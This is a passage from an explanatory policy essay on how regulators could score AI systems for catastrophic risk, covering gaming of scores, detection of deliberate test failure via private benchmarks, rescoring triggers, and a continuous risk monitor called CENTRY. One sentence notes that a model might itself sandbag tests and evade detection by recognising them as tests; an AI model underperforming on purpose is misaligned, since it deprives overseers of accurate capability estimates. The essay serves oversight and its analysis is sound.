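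Even a year without a disaster among a billion users wouldn't show that a chatbot's risk of catastrophe is low. The rule of three would limit the rate only to 3 disasters per billion users a year, so the chatbot could still cause an average of three disasters a year. Adding users lowers the limit per user but not for the system as a whole.

A longer record would help, but too slowly. If thirty similar systems ran for ten years without a disaster, the limit would fall to about 1% a year for each system. That is still far too high for a disaster that could kill a million people, and developers replace their models long before ten years are up. Also, an attacker who could cause the disaster may not have tried yet.

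Incidents and near misses can justify moving a system up the ranking for catastrophic harm. Moving it down requires evidence from capability tests, safeguards or access controls, and an absence of incidents is rarely a good reason to do so.

### How companies can game a score

A company can lower a system's score without making the system safer. Mehta compares this with banking, where regulators let banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets were, and banks chose assumptions that made the assets look safer. Under the later Basel rules, the figure a bank uses for risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion.

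Mehta's standard scoring tables would play a similar role for AI. If the table gave an agent 0.8 for autonomy and the company claimed 0.4, a minimum of 72.5% of the standard score would raise the company's figure to 0.58. The company would also disclose its own overall score beside the standard one, making any large gap obvious. Outside auditors could check the inputs, and the company would face penalties for serious misreporting.

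Companies would still look for weaknesses in the tables, and might, for instance, switch off an agent's riskiest tools on the day of the assessment. Mehta would base the normal controls on results from the past few weeks or quarters, so one good day would help a company less. Basel's regulators had to rebuild their market risk rules from scratch after banks gamed them, so AI scoring tables would probably need regular rewriting too.

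When a company discloses little about a system, the regulator should assume a score close to the worst it considers plausible, and the company can lower that score by providing evidence. If the assumed score is too low, the company gains by staying silent, as it would if its agent's true autonomy were 0.9 and the regulator assumed 0.85.

Developers can also make a model do badly on a test by training it to fail or by running the test with poor tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise the score or lower it, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. They would also have the regulator specify exactly how to run each test. If the regulator got a much better result with the methods the company claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count.

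They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would think the model was poor. That expectation is reasonable for mathematics and coding but not for dangerous-capability tests, where a low score is good publicity and may also spare the company expensive safeguards.

Private benchmarks are a better check on those tests. Suppose a model gets 40% on 200 public questions and 60% on 200 private questions of the same difficulty. The gap is about four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the regulator should ask whether someone trained the model to fail the public test. A gap of five points could easily be due to chance. If the regulator sends private questions to a model on the company's own servers, the company may be able to read them, so the regulator should replace those questions regularly or run the model elsewhere.

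The same comparison might catch sandbagging by the model itself, though not if the model recognised both sets of questions as tests.

### When to score a system again

Even a score assigned honestly goes out of date. Five kinds of event should prompt a new score before the next scheduled review.

| Event | What may have changed | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or permissions | How much the system can do without a person | Whether the system can now complete a forbidden action |
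| Wider access | The number of users and possible attackers | Who the new users are and how the company vetted them |
| Released or stolen weights | Whether the developer's safeguards still apply | The model's test results without safeguards |
| Changed safeguards | The chance that misuse succeeds | Whether attacks that failed before now work |
| A new test result | What evaluators know about the model's capability | Every product that uses the same model |

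Mehta includes two triggers of this kind. The regulator would recalculate a system's score whenever its reach changed, and controls would tighten immediately if a dangerous-capability result exceeded a preset threshold. It makes sense to raise a score quickly after one bad result, which may reveal a new danger, but to lower it slowly because one good result may be due to luck or gaming.

Event triggers work only if someone reports the event. A company may not mention that it has given an internal agent new passwords, and it may not know that someone has stolen its model weights. Regulators should therefore require companies to report these changes, and should also check for unreported ones on fixed dates.

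The six-monthly review that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would update the tests and thresholds without requiring every model to be retested. It can deal with problems that no single event reveals, such as a test that has become too easy. A ranker could check each system for gradual changes at the same time. For example, a product that gains 5% more users a month has 34% more after six months, though no single month's growth looks important.

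Scheduled reviews are too slow to use alone. Suppose a company reviews its ranking every six months, and the day after a review it connects an internal agent to its production systems, raising the agent's reach from 0.02 to 0.2. If the score multiplies reach by other measures, it will be a tenth of what it should be for almost six months. If changes happened at random times, the average delay would be three months.

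Continuous estimation would remove most of the delay. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that updates its estimate of a system's risk after every interaction. It has no access to the system's internal workings. It predicts the next interaction, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimates of three hidden sources of risk, namely the training data, the hardware and the model. The gap between prediction and reality is called surprise:

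**Surprise = −ln(probability the monitor gave to what happened)**

An interaction with a predicted probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of 6.9. Each source of risk also gets a rating from 0 to 1. If a rating is too high, the monitor can restrict a dataset, reduce the available computing power or switch to a safer model.

This could catch changes that a company fails to report, but surprise is a poor measure of danger. Banerjee and Raju accept that an unexpected interaction may be harmless and a harmful one may be predictable. A companion app that encourages dependence in the same way every day would soon score low on surprise. CENTRY therefore bases its decisions on the risk ratings. It can learn to link those ratings to real causes from past cases in which investigators found out what went wrong, but very few such cases exist for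 catastrophes.

CENTRY's basic version also doesn't separately rate tools, human oversight or deployment context, though Banerjee and Raju say that others could add these ratings. These factors matter for several of the events in the table, so for now CENTRY would be more useful for prompting a new assessment than for producing the ranking. Banerjee and Raju also suggest using its alerts, once people have checked them, to record incidents in countries that existing databases cover badly.

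The monitor has to see a system's interactions and be able to change its setup, so it can't cover copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers. For those models, evaluators have to rely on repeated tests.
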